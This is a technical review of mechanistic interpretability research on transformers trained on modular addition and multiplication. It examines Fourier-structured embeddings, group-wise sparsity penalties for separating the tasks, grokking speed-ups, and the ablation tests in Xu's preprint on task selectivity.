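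These influences differ between the small arithmetic networks. The network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* has no layer normalisation, so its embedding table can be rotated while preserving the network's function exactly, but it was trained with a version of Adam. The shared-trunk networks in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* have layer normalisation, which restricts the rotations only slightly. A rotation still preserves the function if it leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place and the next layer's weights absorb layer normalisation's learned factors.

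The evidence doesn't show that Adam sorts tasks into separate columns. The outliers in language models are a few coordinates that stay very large whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that they correspond to no meaningful feature. For arithmetic, *The Discrete-Log Clock* states in an appendix, without a supporting measurement, that each embedding dimension is approximately a single wave in logarithmic order. This would be a clear sign of alignment with the columns, because in a randomly rotated table with four frequencies, most columns would mix several of them.

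A transformer also doesn't need aligned axes to learn. Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these performed as well as models without them. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performs worse under some broader rotations, which mix weights across a layer or the whole network, so the effect of a rotation depends on which weights it mixes.

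### Room for both tasks

An embedding of width 128 has enough dimensions that two tasks don't have to mix. If each task uses four to seven frequencies, as in the multiplication networks, and each frequency takes two directions, then one task needs 8 to 14 directions and two tasks need at most 28, which is less than a quarter of the width.

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), Rangamani, one of Dalal's co-authors, checked the figure of two directions per frequency in a different architecture, a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state. Rangamani trained the network, which had a 256-dimensional embedding, on addition modulo 113. After training, six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) held most of the energy at every stage of the network.

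To find out how many directions the network used, Rangamani split each weight matrix into singular components, ordered by strength, and kept only the strongest. Twelve components of the embedding were enough for 100% accuracy. With only the remaining components, accuracy fell to 0.885%, the chance level for 113 answers. In further runs trained on 30% to 70% of the pairs, there were six to eight significant frequencies, and the rank of the embedding was always twice that number. At eight frequencies per task, two tasks would need 32 directions.

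The study covers only addition, but its results illustrate how mixing depends on the choice of axes. In the output layer, the twelve components fell into six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. The embedding's components did not separate this way, and the strongest combined waves of frequencies 47 and 29. When several components have similar strength, the decomposition can return almost any rotated version of them, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the two frequencies overlap.

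Rangamani used the pairs in the output layer to delete frequencies one at a time. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. As more were removed, accuracy fell to 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four and chance after all six. In the other layers, deleting one frequency also weakened others.

Trained embeddings can use somewhat more than two directions per frequency. The four multiplication frequencies in *The Discrete-Log Clock* should take up seven directions, because frequency 56 needs only one, but the study reports an effective rank of 10.3 for the embedding. Weak leftover components may account for the difference. Even at that rank, two tasks using separate directions would take up only about 21 of the 128 embedding dimensions.

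In at least one setting, transformers with spare dimensions use them to keep tasks separate, though having the room does not guarantee this. Shai and colleagues trained a network on sequences of 432 different tokens. Each token encoded one symbol from each of five independent random processes, three with three symbols and two with four. The network saw only the token numbers, but its embedding table ended up with about 12 significant directions, the number the five processes need if each has its own (3 × 2 + 2 × 3). Later in the network, the main two directions for each process were close to perpendicular to those for the others. The arrangement was much the same at a width of 480 as at 120, so lack of space did not cause it.

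These subspaces were tilted, since Shai and colleagues found them by looking for the directions of greatest variance, without reference to the columns. The result makes the same arrangement plausible for addition and multiplication, but only by analogy, because the five processes were independent, whereas addition and multiplication take the same two numbers as input.

The capacity count also distinguishes entanglement from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features in a plane cannot all be perpendicular. If they point 120 degrees apart, each one contributes −0.5 to a reading of either of the others. A network can tolerate such interference when only a few features are active at a time. Neither condition holds here, because the two tasks' 28 directions fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping, and every nonzero number has a position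 on all of the circles at once, so the waves are always active. If the addition and multiplication subspaces do overlap in a network of this width, the cause must lie in training. At a width of 16, the subspaces of two tasks with seven frequencies each would have to overlap.

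## Group-wise sparsity as a way to separate the tasks

Ordinary training does little to push addition and multiplication into different columns of the embedding table. An experimenter can encourage this separation by adding a penalty to the training loss, as Dalal and colleagues did in their ICML 2026 paper. The method is called group-wise sparsity, where a "group" is a block of dimensions, not an algebraic group.

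Dalal and colleagues find that addition and subtraction share a Fourier spectrum, while the spectra of addition and multiplication are entangled. They claim that an ℓ1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of absolute values) disentangles the tasks' spectra when applied to blocks of embedding dimensions. They also claim that applying the penalty to the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output layers lets networks bypass grokking and train up to three times faster.

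The published abstract contains about one sentence on each claim. It gives no modulus, network size, number of seeds or block size, and it reports no intervention on a disentangled network. The claim about addition and subtraction is the best supported, because the transfer experiments at p = 97 agree with it. The others have little independent support. The abstract also contains no formulas, so all formulas for the penalty below are reconstructions based on the Fourier sums that Rangamani applied to the embedding and output layers of a recurrent network.

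### A penalty on the whole table

For column j of a table at p = 97, take the sums A(k) and B(k) of the additive spectrum, multiply them by √(2/97) and call the results aⱼ(k) and bⱼ(k). With this scaling, and with the column's average as one further coefficient, the squared coefficients add up to the column's squared length. The reconstructed loss is

L = L(task) + λ Σⱼ Σₖ ( |aⱼ(k)| + |bⱼ(k)| ).

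Here L(task) is the usual error on the answers, j runs over the 128 columns, k runs from 1 to 48, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another sum of the same form penalizes the output layer's weights, which also form a table with one row per candidate answer.

The absolute values in the penalty produce sparsity. A column of length 1 has a penalty of 1 if it consists of a single cosine, 2 if its energy is split among four coefficients of 0.5, and 6.9 if it is split equally among 48 coefficients. Weight decay penalizes all three columns equally because they have the same length.

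The penalty also removes weak coefficients completely. In plain gradient descent, it moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount at each step, whatever its size. If that amount is 0.001 and the task loss doesn't counteract it, a coefficient of 0.02 reaches zero after twenty steps, while a coefficient of 1 is still 0.98. Weight decay would shrink both by the same percentage.

However, a network can halve the penalty without changing its answers by halving its whole table and doubling the weights applied to it. Weight decay on the later layers limits this. A penalty on the share of energy outside the strongest frequencies would prevent it, because shares don't change when the whole table shrinks.

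Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause had already regularised a transform in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*. They used the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a counterpart of the Fourier transform for functions of bit strings.

### One penalty per block

Suppose now that the experimenter reserves columns 1 to 64 for addition and columns 65 to 128 for multiplication. Let a*ⱼ(k) and b*ⱼ(k) be the coefficients of column j with the numbers in logarithmic order, again scaled to preserve the column's length. The reconstructed loss becomes

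L = L(task) + λ₁ Σⱼ Σₖ ( |aⱼ(k)| + |bⱼ(k)| ) + λ₂ Σⱼ Σₖ ( |a*ⱼ(k)| + |b*ⱼ(k)| ),

where j runs from 1 to 64 in the λ₁ sum and from 65 to 128 in the λ₂ sum. The entry for zero has no place in the logarithmic order, so one can penalise its absolute value separately or leave it alone.

Each block is assumed to have its own order, because Dalal and colleagues do not specify in their abstract how the blocks differ. Something must differ, because an ℓ1 penalty is a sum over columns. If both blocks used the same transform and strength, their penalties would add up to the whole-table penalty, and the border between columns 64 and 65 would have no effect. A separate transform for each block is the most natural reading, since the tasks Dalal and colleagues want to separate belong to different groups.

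### The cost of a wave in the wrong order

The penalty depends on the order used. For example, the column that marks the squares modulo 7, scaled to length 1, is a single wave in logarithmic order and has a penalty of 1. In the usual order, it is a sum of three sines with coefficients of 0.577, and the penalty is 1.73.

At p = 97 the gap is much wider. It is easiest to calculate for complex waves. A multiplicative wave has 96 nonzero entries of size 1, so scaling it to length 1 means dividing by √96. Because every relevant Gauss sum has size √97, the wave's coefficient on each of the 96 nonconstant additive waves has size

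√97 / (√96 · √97) = 1/√96,

and its coefficient on the constant wave is 0. The penalty is 96 · 1/√96 = √96, or about 9.8. An additive wave of length 1 has a penalty of 1.

Embedding tables contain real numbers, and for these the gap is somewhat smaller. In the usual order, a real multiplicative wave with a frequency k between 1 and 47 consists of either 48 cosines or 48 sines. At length 1, its coefficient at additive frequency h is

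(2/√96) cos(β − 2πk log(h)/96),

where β is a fixed angle that depends on the wave's phase and on the Gauss sum. For most k, the angles spread evenly as h runs from 1 to 48, and the absolute value of the cosine averages about 2/π. The penalty is then about

48 · (2/√96) · (2/π) = (2/π)√96 ≈ 6.2.

The exact penalty depends on frequency and phase, and ranges from 4.9 to 6.9, with both extremes at k = 24. In logarithmic order, the same wave has a penalty of 1 if it is a pure cosine or sine, and at most 1.41 if it is a mixture of the two. An additive wave in the multiplication block also has a penalty of about 6.2.

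| Wave of length 1 | Cost in the addition block | Cost in the multiplication block |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | about 6.2 |
| Multiplicative | about 6.2 | 1 |

Each task's waves therefore incur a smaller penalty in their own block, and the penalty removes the freedom to rotate the table. In the earlier four-column example, every column is scaled to length 1, columns 1 and 2 are penalised in the usual order, and columns 3 and 4 are penalised in logarithmic order. The separated table has a penalty of 4. After the 45-degree rotation, each column holds one wave of each kind at 71% of its strength, and the penalty rises to about 20.5.

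Training should also be able to move from the mixed table to the separated one. At a rotation angle t, the penalty on each column is about cos t + 6.2 sin t, which falls steadily as t goes from 81 degrees to 0. The penalty would rise along the way only for a table that starts out almost completely swapped, with addition in the multiplication block. This calculation ignores the task loss, which could add other obstacles.

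A single additive penalty on all four columns would also favour the separated table, with a penalty of 14.5 against 20.5, because an ℓ1 penalty favours alignment with the columns in general. But the penalty would be the same whichever columns held each task. It would also penalise every multiplicative wave about six times as much as an additive one, so a strong version could hinder multiplication.

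### Why a group lasso would not do the same job

The group lasso is a standard penalty with a similar name and a different effect. For blocks of equal size it is

λ Σ ‖E(g)‖,

where the sum runs over the blocks g, and ‖E(g)‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in block g. It can drive every entry of a block to zero at once and so switch off the whole block. Inside a block that survives, it has no preference for a few strong frequencies. The order of the numbers makes no difference to it either, since reordering leaves the squares unchanged.

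For a table with one additive and one multiplicative wave, each of length 1, and with λ = 1, the two penalties compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Group lasso | ℓ1 penalty, each block in its own order |
|---|---|---|
| One task in each block | 2 | 2 |
| Both tasks spread equally over both blocks | 2 | about 10.2 |
| Both tasks in the addition block | 1.41 | about 7.2 |

The group lasso penalty is the same for separated and mixed tables, and lower for a table with both tasks in one block, so used alone it would tend to pool the tasks. It could still help determine how many blocks a network needs, or be combined with an ℓ1 penalty that sorts the waves. The abstract describes ℓ1 regularisation applied to blocks, which suggests the plain sum of absolute values.

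### How much the penalty speeds up training

The factor of three that Dalal and colleagues report is a maximum. They do not give a typical value or describe the network they compared with. Zhang's informal project page, *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, allows a rough check. Zhang trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 and penalised the energy outside the embedding's five strongest frequencies.

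| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Passes until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 55,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,361 |
| 0.1 | 5,290 |
| 1 | 2,156 |
| 10 | 1,416 |

Zhang calls this a 39-fold speed-up. The trend with λ is regular enough that the effect is probably real, but the factor of 39 comes from one run per setting and a slow baseline. In the grid of runs, the network without a penalty had still not grokked at 55,000 passes, and the figure comes from a separate run. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked after about 10,000 passes at p = 113. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained a similar network from ten random seeds, and only two had grokked by pass 50,000. Baselines vary so much that factors of 3 and 39 from different set-ups are hardly comparable.

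A sparsity penalty doesn't always remove the delay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found that a small sparsity penalty leads to grokking, in which the network generalises late. The penalty probably has to be fairly strong to remove the delay, which would fit Zhang's numbers.

Faster grokking is also weak evidence that a Fourier basis is responsible, because methods that use no knowledge of Fourier components are reported to speed it up too. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* shortens or removes the delay before generalisation by making learning equally fast along all the main directions of the gradient. A forum post, *a simple method for accelerating grokking*, reports success from letting the network overfit and then penalising the overall size of its weights.

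Zhang's tests with other penalties are more relevant. On addition, keeping five directions without specifying which ones did not lead to grokking. On multiplication, the network stalled with or without the additive Fourier penalty. A penalty that favours a few strong directions in any basis made the multiplication network grok after 23,217 passes, but it reduced the addition embedding to a single direction, and the addition network stalled. These are again single runs, but they fit the calculation above, in which a penalty in the wrong order works against a task's own waves.

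Zhang also tried both operations in one network, with an operation token and a penalty that rewarded concentration in both orders. A one-layer network reached 26% accuracy on addition and 16% on multiplication. The best two-layer network reached 33% and 63%, and no network grokked both tasks within 200,000 passes. Zhang concludes that a single transformer layer cannot hold both algorithms.

That conclusion goes too far, because the penalty may have caused the failure. The one-layer network's embedding had 78% of its energy at the strongest frequencies in the usual order and 77% in logarithmic order. If a table at p = 59 divided its energy equally between five frequencies of each kind, both figures would be about 59%. The measured figures may be higher because training found patterns that look fairly concentrated in both orders and suit neither task, or because Zhang measured the two figures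 on different parts of the table. The page describes no division into blocks, so the experiment is not a failed replication of Dalal and colleagues' method.

### Splits built in from the start

Hampton and colleagues wrote the waves into chosen embedding dimensions before training, instead of rewarding a split during training. For p = 113, they used cosines and sines at the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network, and training could then change these values. Some of the networks also used a "spherical" design from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which rescales the internal vector to length 1 after every step and scores each answer by its angle to that vector.

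| Set-up for addition | Seeds that grokked by pass 50,000 | Mean pass among those |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, weight decay | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Fourier start, weight decay | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Fourier start, no weight decay | 0 of 10 | none |
| Random start, spherical, no weight decay | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Fourier start, spherical, no weight decay | 10 of 10 | 720 |

No network grokked without weight decay or the spherical design, so having the right waves in the table was evidently not enough. The choice of frequencies mattered little. In the spherical design, five random sets of five frequencies gave means between 760 and 880 passes.

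The starting waves also didn't come to dominate the embedding table. After 50,000 passes, the five chosen frequencies held only about 15% of the variance in the spherical networks' embeddings, compared with 9% if all 56 frequencies were equally strong. These networks had neither weight decay nor a sparsity penalty, so nothing in their training removed the other components. A Fourier penalty, by contrast, would act on the table at every training step.

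Hampton and colleagues trained each network on one operation, so they did not test a split between tasks. However, their results for other operations complicate the idea that a network learns a task when the table holds the waves that task needs. Subtraction needs the same waves as addition, but only one of ten subtraction networks grokked with the same additive starting values and the spherical design. All ten multiplication networks grokked under those conditions, after 1,080 passes on average. The team did no matching runs from a random start for either operation, so the cause is unclear.

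Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, used an embedding whose blocks stay fixed during training. Each prime q from 3 to 59 has its own block, which contains cosines and sines of periods q, q², and so on up to q⁶. They trained networks on this embedding to add modulo one of the primes. Deleting the block for that prime should then make the network's answers wrong, while deleting any other block should have little effect.

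With ten or more primes in the table, deleting the task's own block lowered accuracy by 82 to 92 percentage points, and deleting another block lowered it by 3 to 9 points on average. With eight primes or fewer, the effect of deleting another block was mostly indistinguishable from zero.

The prediction extends to moduli that are products of different primes. For addition modulo 21, the network needs the blocks for 3 and 7. For example, 13 + 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 7. The only number below 21 with these remainders is 7, which is the right answer.

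Hwang and colleagues also ran a control that shuffled the same cosines and sines randomly among the blocks. Deleting the block nominally assigned to the task now reduced performance by 10 to 55 points, and deleting other blocks reduced it by 14 to 46. The table contained the same information as before, but single blocks no longer corresponded to single tasks. This comes close to directly demonstrating why entanglement makes targeted interventions harder.

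All results come from one random seed, although those for single primes cover 35 configurations. Each network learned only addition at one modulus, so the blocks separate moduli, which is an easier problem than separating addition from multiplication at the same modulus. Hwang and colleagues prove that any linear map that respects the rotations of all the circles must keep the blocks apart. But their trained classifier is not linear, and they leave open why gradient descent finds a solution that respects the rotations.

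Other designs come closer to handling both operations. Bae and Lee, in *Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings*, combine a number's value with its remainders to preserve both additive and multiplicative structure, though they tested it on problems in algebraic combinatorics. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) tries to separate the tasks through the network's layers, and compares architectures of equal size on addition and multiplication modulo 97.

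### Does the penalty reveal a split or impose one?

With a block-wise penalty, the experimenter decides which columns belong to which task and what each task's waves look like. A neat division in the trained table therefore shows mainly that the penalty worked. Dalal and colleagues report that addition and multiplication remain entangled when the network is trained without the penalty, so the network would not have divided them on its own.

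When a model learns only addition, the whole-table penalty speeds up learning of a kind of solution that ordinary training also finds. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two networks without attention on addition modulo 97, and all three reached sparse Fourier embeddings without any Fourier penalty. The block-wise penalty differs because it also imposes a border between two blocks, which ordinary training does not produce.

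The penalty may not have changed what the network computes. If the two tasks already occupied perpendicular subspaces that weren't aligned with the columns, a rotation would be enough to align them. If the subspaces overlapped, the penalty must have separated them. Measuring the principal angles between the subspaces in networks trained with and without the penalty would distinguish these cases. The abstract doesn't include these angles or the disentangled networks' accuracy on each task, and separating the tasks would be of little use if accuracy fell on one of them.

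The method also needs the right basis in advance. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) raises this problem for Fourier features in general and gives modular division as a case where periodic features may not apply. Division is a poor example, because dividing by a nonzero number means subtracting its logarithm, so the multiplication block should work well for it. But we know the logarithmic order only because number theorists worked out the structure of multiplication long ago. Even with that knowledge, a penalty designed before *The Discrete-Log Clock* would probably have used the additive order and penalised multiplication's waves six times too heavily. When a task's structure is unknown, the method has no transform to penalise.

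A simple control would be to penalise the second block with the numbers in a random order, which would show how much the basis matters. The penalty on a multiplicative wave would then typically be about 7.8 in that block and about 6.2 in the addition block, so the penalty should not push multiplication into the second block. If multiplication moved there anyway, something other than the choice of basis would be separating the tasks.

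The best reply to the objection is that the split can be useful even if the experimenter imposed it. Someone who wants to be able to remove multiplication from a network later doesn't need the separation to arise naturally. Blocks let them do this by setting 64 known columns to zero, without first having to find the right directions, as they would with tilted subspaces. Hwang and colleagues' shuffled control supports this, because the same features allowed selective deletion only when they were sorted into the right blocks.

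How far the reply holds depends on whether the network uses the sorted waves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of the number embeddings that language models learn, found that a clean spectrum doesn't guarantee this. A recurrent network developed an even stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear classifier could not read a number's last digit from its embedding better than chance, because larger variation among numbers with the same last digit obscured the signal. Directions with Fourier structure are also unreliable for changing a large language model's answers. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found that steering along them worked in about half the attempts in Llama 3.1 and hardly ever in Gemma 4.

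The waves are more likely to matter in a small arithmetic network, since Nanda and colleagues' ablations linked them to the answers for addition. But the penalty applies only to the embedding and output layers. The attention heads and neurons in between can read all 128 columns, so they could mix addition and multiplication again.

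## Tests of whether the task circuits are separate

Researchers can test whether a network computes addition and multiplication separately by removing the part thought to handle addition and measuring accuracy on both tasks.

### What a separation test has to show

If the circuits are separate, removing addition's component should lower accuracy on addition and spare multiplication, and removing multiplication's component should do the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the classic case, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. Showing only that a removal lowers accuracy on addition and spares multiplication is not enough, because addition could be the more fragile task and fail first under any damage.

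Any removal also does some general harm, so the test needs a control that removes a random component of the same size. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this for language models by comparing each deletion of the directions that encode a property with deletion of the same number of random directions. The control can reverse a conclusion. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three deletion methods. For one of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the directions the method had picked in two out of three cases.

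Which layers are damaged can also affect the result. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removes parameters proportionally from every layer, so that damage to a single critical layer cannot explain the result.

A complementary test keeps the component and deletes everything else. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber ran both tests in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, favouring accuracy on one task and penalising every weight kept. They then inverted the mask to delete exactly the weights needed for that task. One of their recurrent networks calculated two sums modulo 100 from separate inputs. With only the weights for the first sum, it scored 100% on that sum and 1% (chance) on the second. With the mask inverted, it scored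 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) combines both versions with the random control in language models. Removing the neurons it had linked to arithmetic quickly degraded the models' arithmetic, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

A network can pass all these tests without having separate circuits. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which distributed networks with no separable parts produced double dissociations. This is most likely when the experimenter can choose from a vast number of directions in which to change the weights. Suppose a network has 300,000 weights and each task's error responds strongly to only a few hundred of these directions. The experimenter can then take a direction that matters for addition, subtract the part that matters for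 multiplication, and usually be left with a change that harms only addition. This can work even if both tasks use every weight.

### Three tasks in one network

The main test for transformers is in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, a February 2026 preprint by Yongzhong Xu. Xu trained shared-trunk networks on x + y, x · y and x² + y² modulo 97, in three sizes and with five strengths of weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0, apparently with one network for each of the 15 combinations. All of them grokked all three tasks, with an average test accuracy above 97%.

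The quadratic task suits a third set of waves. If the embedding contains cos(2πkn²/97) and the corresponding sine, each number n is represented by an angle proportional to n², and the later layers can add these angles as they would for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, these waves spread over all frequencies, as the waves for multiplication do. There is therefore no obvious reason for the three tasks to share embedding components, although a network could instead compute the squares in a later layer.

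### Removing gradient directions

A task's gradient lists how fast the task's error changes with each weight. For each task, Xu calculated the covariance matrix of these gradients and took its top eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the gradients vary most. Small changes to the weights along these directions tend to have large effects on the task. Xu then removed the ten strongest directions from the trained network. If θ is the list of all final weights and v₁, …, v₁₀ are the directions, scaled to length 1, the new weights are

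θ′ = θ − Σ (vᵢ · θ) vᵢ.

A selectivity index summarises the effect. For task A it is

S(A) = (own damage − collateral damage) / (own damage + collateral damage),

where own damage is the drop in accuracy on A and collateral damage is the average drop on the other two tasks. The index is 1 if only A suffers and 0 if the other tasks suffer as much as A.

Removing addition's ten directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most 1%. The index, averaged over the three tasks, was above 0.96 in all 15 conditions. When Xu removed the directions for addition and multiplication together, accuracy on the quadratic task fell by less than 1%. These results appear to show a consistent double dissociation.

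The index says nothing about the size of the damage, however. A loss of 20 points on one task and 0.2 on the others gives

(20 − 0.2) / (20 + 0.2) = 0.98,

and so does a loss of 1 point and 0.01. Hwang and colleagues' fixed prime blocks show how misleading this can be. Deleting the task's own block there cost 82 to 92 points and deleting another block cost 3 to 9. By the same formula that is an index of between 0.80 and 0.94, lower than Xu's, although the intervention came much closer to switching the task off. Xu's networks still answered roughly 65 to 90% of additions correctly after the removal, compared with about 1% for guessing. The ten directions affect addition, but most of the addition circuit evidently survives without them.

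### The part played by the output layers

A bigger problem is that each task has its own output layer. In the smallest network, the three output layers hold 37,539 of the 315,427 weights. The addition error does not depend on the multiplication output layer, so addition's gradient is exactly zero there. Damaging the addition output layer therefore affects only addition, by design, regardless of how the trunk works.

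*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* describes removing the directions from "the final weight vector", which suggests that the output layers were included. If so, a trunk with no selectivity could still produce a high index. Suppose that when addition's directions are removed, addition loses 20 points through damage to its output layer, and every task, including addition, loses 0.2 points through damage to the trunk. The own damage is then 20.2, the collateral damage is 0.2, and the index is again 0.98.

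The preprint also gives a selectivity index of 0.65 to 0.88 for the "trunk interior", which likewise suggests partial selectivity. At 0.65, the other tasks lose about 2.1 points for every 10 points that the target task loses, and at 0.88 they lose about 0.6. The preprint does not explain how this measurement differs from the one that gave values above 0.96. If the trunk-interior figures leave out the output layers, they are better evidence of whether the shared layers contain separate circuits.

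The preprint reports no control with random directions, although Xu used one in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026). In that paper, Xu altered the gradients of similar networks during training and found that a random alteration of the same strength had no effect.

Ten random directions are too few for a suitable control in the trained networks. The weight space has 315,427 dimensions, so ten random directions contain on average only 0.003% of the weight vector's squared length, and removing them would change almost nothing. Removing gradient directions would probably have a larger effect even in a network with completely shared circuits. A fairer control would change the weights by the same total amount as removing the gradient directions does, with the same distribution over the layers.

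### Weights or activations?

Xu interprets the selectivity as separation in "activation space". Activations are the values a network computes for a particular input, such as the 128 entries of the vector passing from one layer to the next. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers commonly ablate activations by replacing them with zeros, their average or the values from a different input, or by adding noise. These methods don't change the weights, but Xu's procedure does, as the preprint describes it.

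The preprint's main thesis is that the circuits are separate in the activations and entangled in the weights. An intervention on the weights is poor evidence that the circuits are separate in the activations. It shows that some weight changes affect one task more than the others, which could be true whether or not the tasks use different directions in the activations.

Xu's second measurement, the overlap between the tasks' gradient subspaces in each trunk layer, may come closer to testing whether the circuits are separate. The average overlaps range from 0.06 to 0.12, which Xu calls nearly orthogonal. Xu states in the introduction that the overlap is below 0.08, but 7 of the 15 conditions exceed that, as does the overall average of 0.083.

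The preprint gives neither a formula for the overlap nor the number of dimensions of the space. If the measure is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, as in Shai and colleagues' work, then the expected overlap of two random ten-dimensional subspaces is 10 divided by the number of dimensions of the space. The last column of the table shows this value for activations.

| Network | Width | Trunk layers | Selectivity index | Reported overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
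|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 128 | 2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.061–0.087 | 0.078 |
| Medium | 128 | 4 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.069–0.120 | 0.078 |
| Large | 256 | 4 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.062–0.109 | 0.039 |

On this reading, the subspaces in the small network overlap about as much as random ones, and those in the large network overlap about twice as much. Random subspaces are fairly close to perpendicular, so the tasks could still be easy to tell apart. But the overlaps would not be evidence that training had separated the subspaces.

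The conclusion changes if Xu measured the overlap between directions in the weights. One layer of the small network has about 132,000 weights, so the overlap expected by chance is below 0.0001. An overlap of 0.06 would be hundreds of times higher than that and would be evidence of shared structure, although the subspaces would still be far from identical.

In the companion paper, Xu found that the cosine similarity between the weights of the three output layers stayed between −0.01 and 0.008, and concluded that the tasks are read out in geometrically separate directions. But two random lists of 12,416 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.009 in absolute value, so unrelated weights would give similar results.

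The cosine can be zero even if both output layers read the same direction. Suppose both layers read only u, a direction of length 1 in the 128-dimensional space. The addition layer's weights are then puᵀ and the multiplication layer's are quᵀ, where p and q list how strongly u affects each of the 97 answers. The numerator of the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is (p · q)(u · u) = p · q, so the cosine is zero whenever p and q are perpendicular.

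### Splitting up the weight matrices

If each task had its own compact set of components in the weights, a matrix decomposition might find it. Xu tried three decompositions on the change in the weights during training, ΔW = W(final) − W(initial).

- Per-matrix singular value decomposition splits each trunk matrix into components, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. Xu kept only the strongest components of every matrix, all at the same time.
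- Joint singular value decomposition flattens each matrix into a long row, stacks the rows (12 in the small network and 24 in the others) and keeps the strongest patterns across them.
- Trajectory principal component analysis (PCA) works on a series of saved copies of the network from different points in training. It finds the main directions in which the weights moved away from their starting values and keeps only the part of the final change along those directions.

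The accuracies below are averages over the three tasks. They come from tests in which Xu rebuilt only the trunk and left the embedding and output layers at their final values.

| What Xu kept | Accuracy across the 15 conditions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98–100% |
| 64 components per matrix | 3–87% |
| Half of the joint components | 1–11% |
| 3 trajectory components | 57–99% |
| 5 trajectory components | 93–99% |

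Some claims in the text are again stronger than the results support. According to the introduction, keeping 64 components per matrix reduces accuracy to about 1%, but at the weakest weight decay the networks still reached 67 to 87%. According to the abstract, three to five trajectory components recover over 95% of final accuracy, but with three components the small network at a weight decay of 0.3 reached only 57%.

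Xu concludes that neither singular value decomposition can isolate task-specific structure, and compares the encoding to a hologram. Truncation does not test this conclusion, because it discards the weakest components regardless of which tasks depend on them. Finding a component specific to addition would require deleting components individually, or in sets chosen for their effect on addition, and comparing the results across the three tasks. Xu reports such a comparison only for trajectory components, where removing any one of the first three destroyed performance on all three tasks.

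### Why truncation may fail anyway

The way Xu measured the change in the weights could explain the failed truncations more simply. At a weight decay of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, the optimiser shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, separately from the gradient update. By the time the small network grokked, after about 25,000 steps, the direct contribution of an initial weight had shrunk by a factor of about 70 billion. At a weight decay of 0.1, where grokking took about 157,000 steps, the factor is about 7 million.

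The final matrices therefore contain almost nothing of their random starting values, and ΔW contains all of those values with their signs reversed. Xu truncated ΔW and then added the initial matrix back. Any part of the reversed starting values that truncation removed could no longer cancel the corresponding part of the initial matrix, which remained in the rebuilt network as noise. Even a final matrix with only a few components could fail this test.

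The reported spectra fit this explanation. In the two networks of width 128, 50 to 52% of the components covered 90% of the energy in ΔW, and 79 to 80% covered 99%. For pure noise in matrices of the same shapes, random matrix theory gives averages of about 56% and 82%. Xu found that stronger weight decay made truncation more harmful without changing the spectrum, and inferred that more of the network's computation then depends on the weak components. Leftover noise could also explain this result, because stronger weight decay leaves smaller final weights, which the same amount of noise would disrupt more.

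Small changes of this kind are enough to break such networks. In the companion paper, Xu rescaled the whole change in the weights by 0.95, giving a mixture of 95% of the final weights and 5% of the initial ones. Accuracy fell to chance, as it did with a factor of 1.05. Keeping only the largest half of the entries in the change, which held 99.3% of its energy, also left accuracy at chance. Truncation to 64 components discards roughly 10% of the energy in a matrix of width 128, so its failure is weak evidence about how the tasks are arranged.

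A better test would truncate the final matrices themselves. Rangamani did this with a recurrent network trained on addition, and twelve components of the embedding were enough. The same may not be true of the trunk. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found that the features networks learn for modular arithmetic are circulant, meaning each row of the matrix is the previous one shifted by one place, and that they are not low-rank even though low-rank solutions exist. Modular arithmetic itself may therefore make the trunk hard to compress, even if the tasks are not entangled.

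Another weakness of the joint decomposition is that it compares matrices entry by entry, which pairs attention weights with feed-forward weights only because of their positions in memory. Renumbering the feed-forward neurons would change the result without changing what the network computes. If the flattened matrices are nearly perpendicular, as long, unrelated vectors usually are, keeping half of the joint components is much like deleting half of the matrices.

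### What the trajectory components contain

Trajectory PCA succeeds because copies saved late in training are close to the final network, so their main directions must contain most of the final change. Each component has as many entries as the set of weights it rebuilds, so storing five components takes five times as much space as storing the final weights. A few components are therefore not a compact representation of the network, as Xu describes them.

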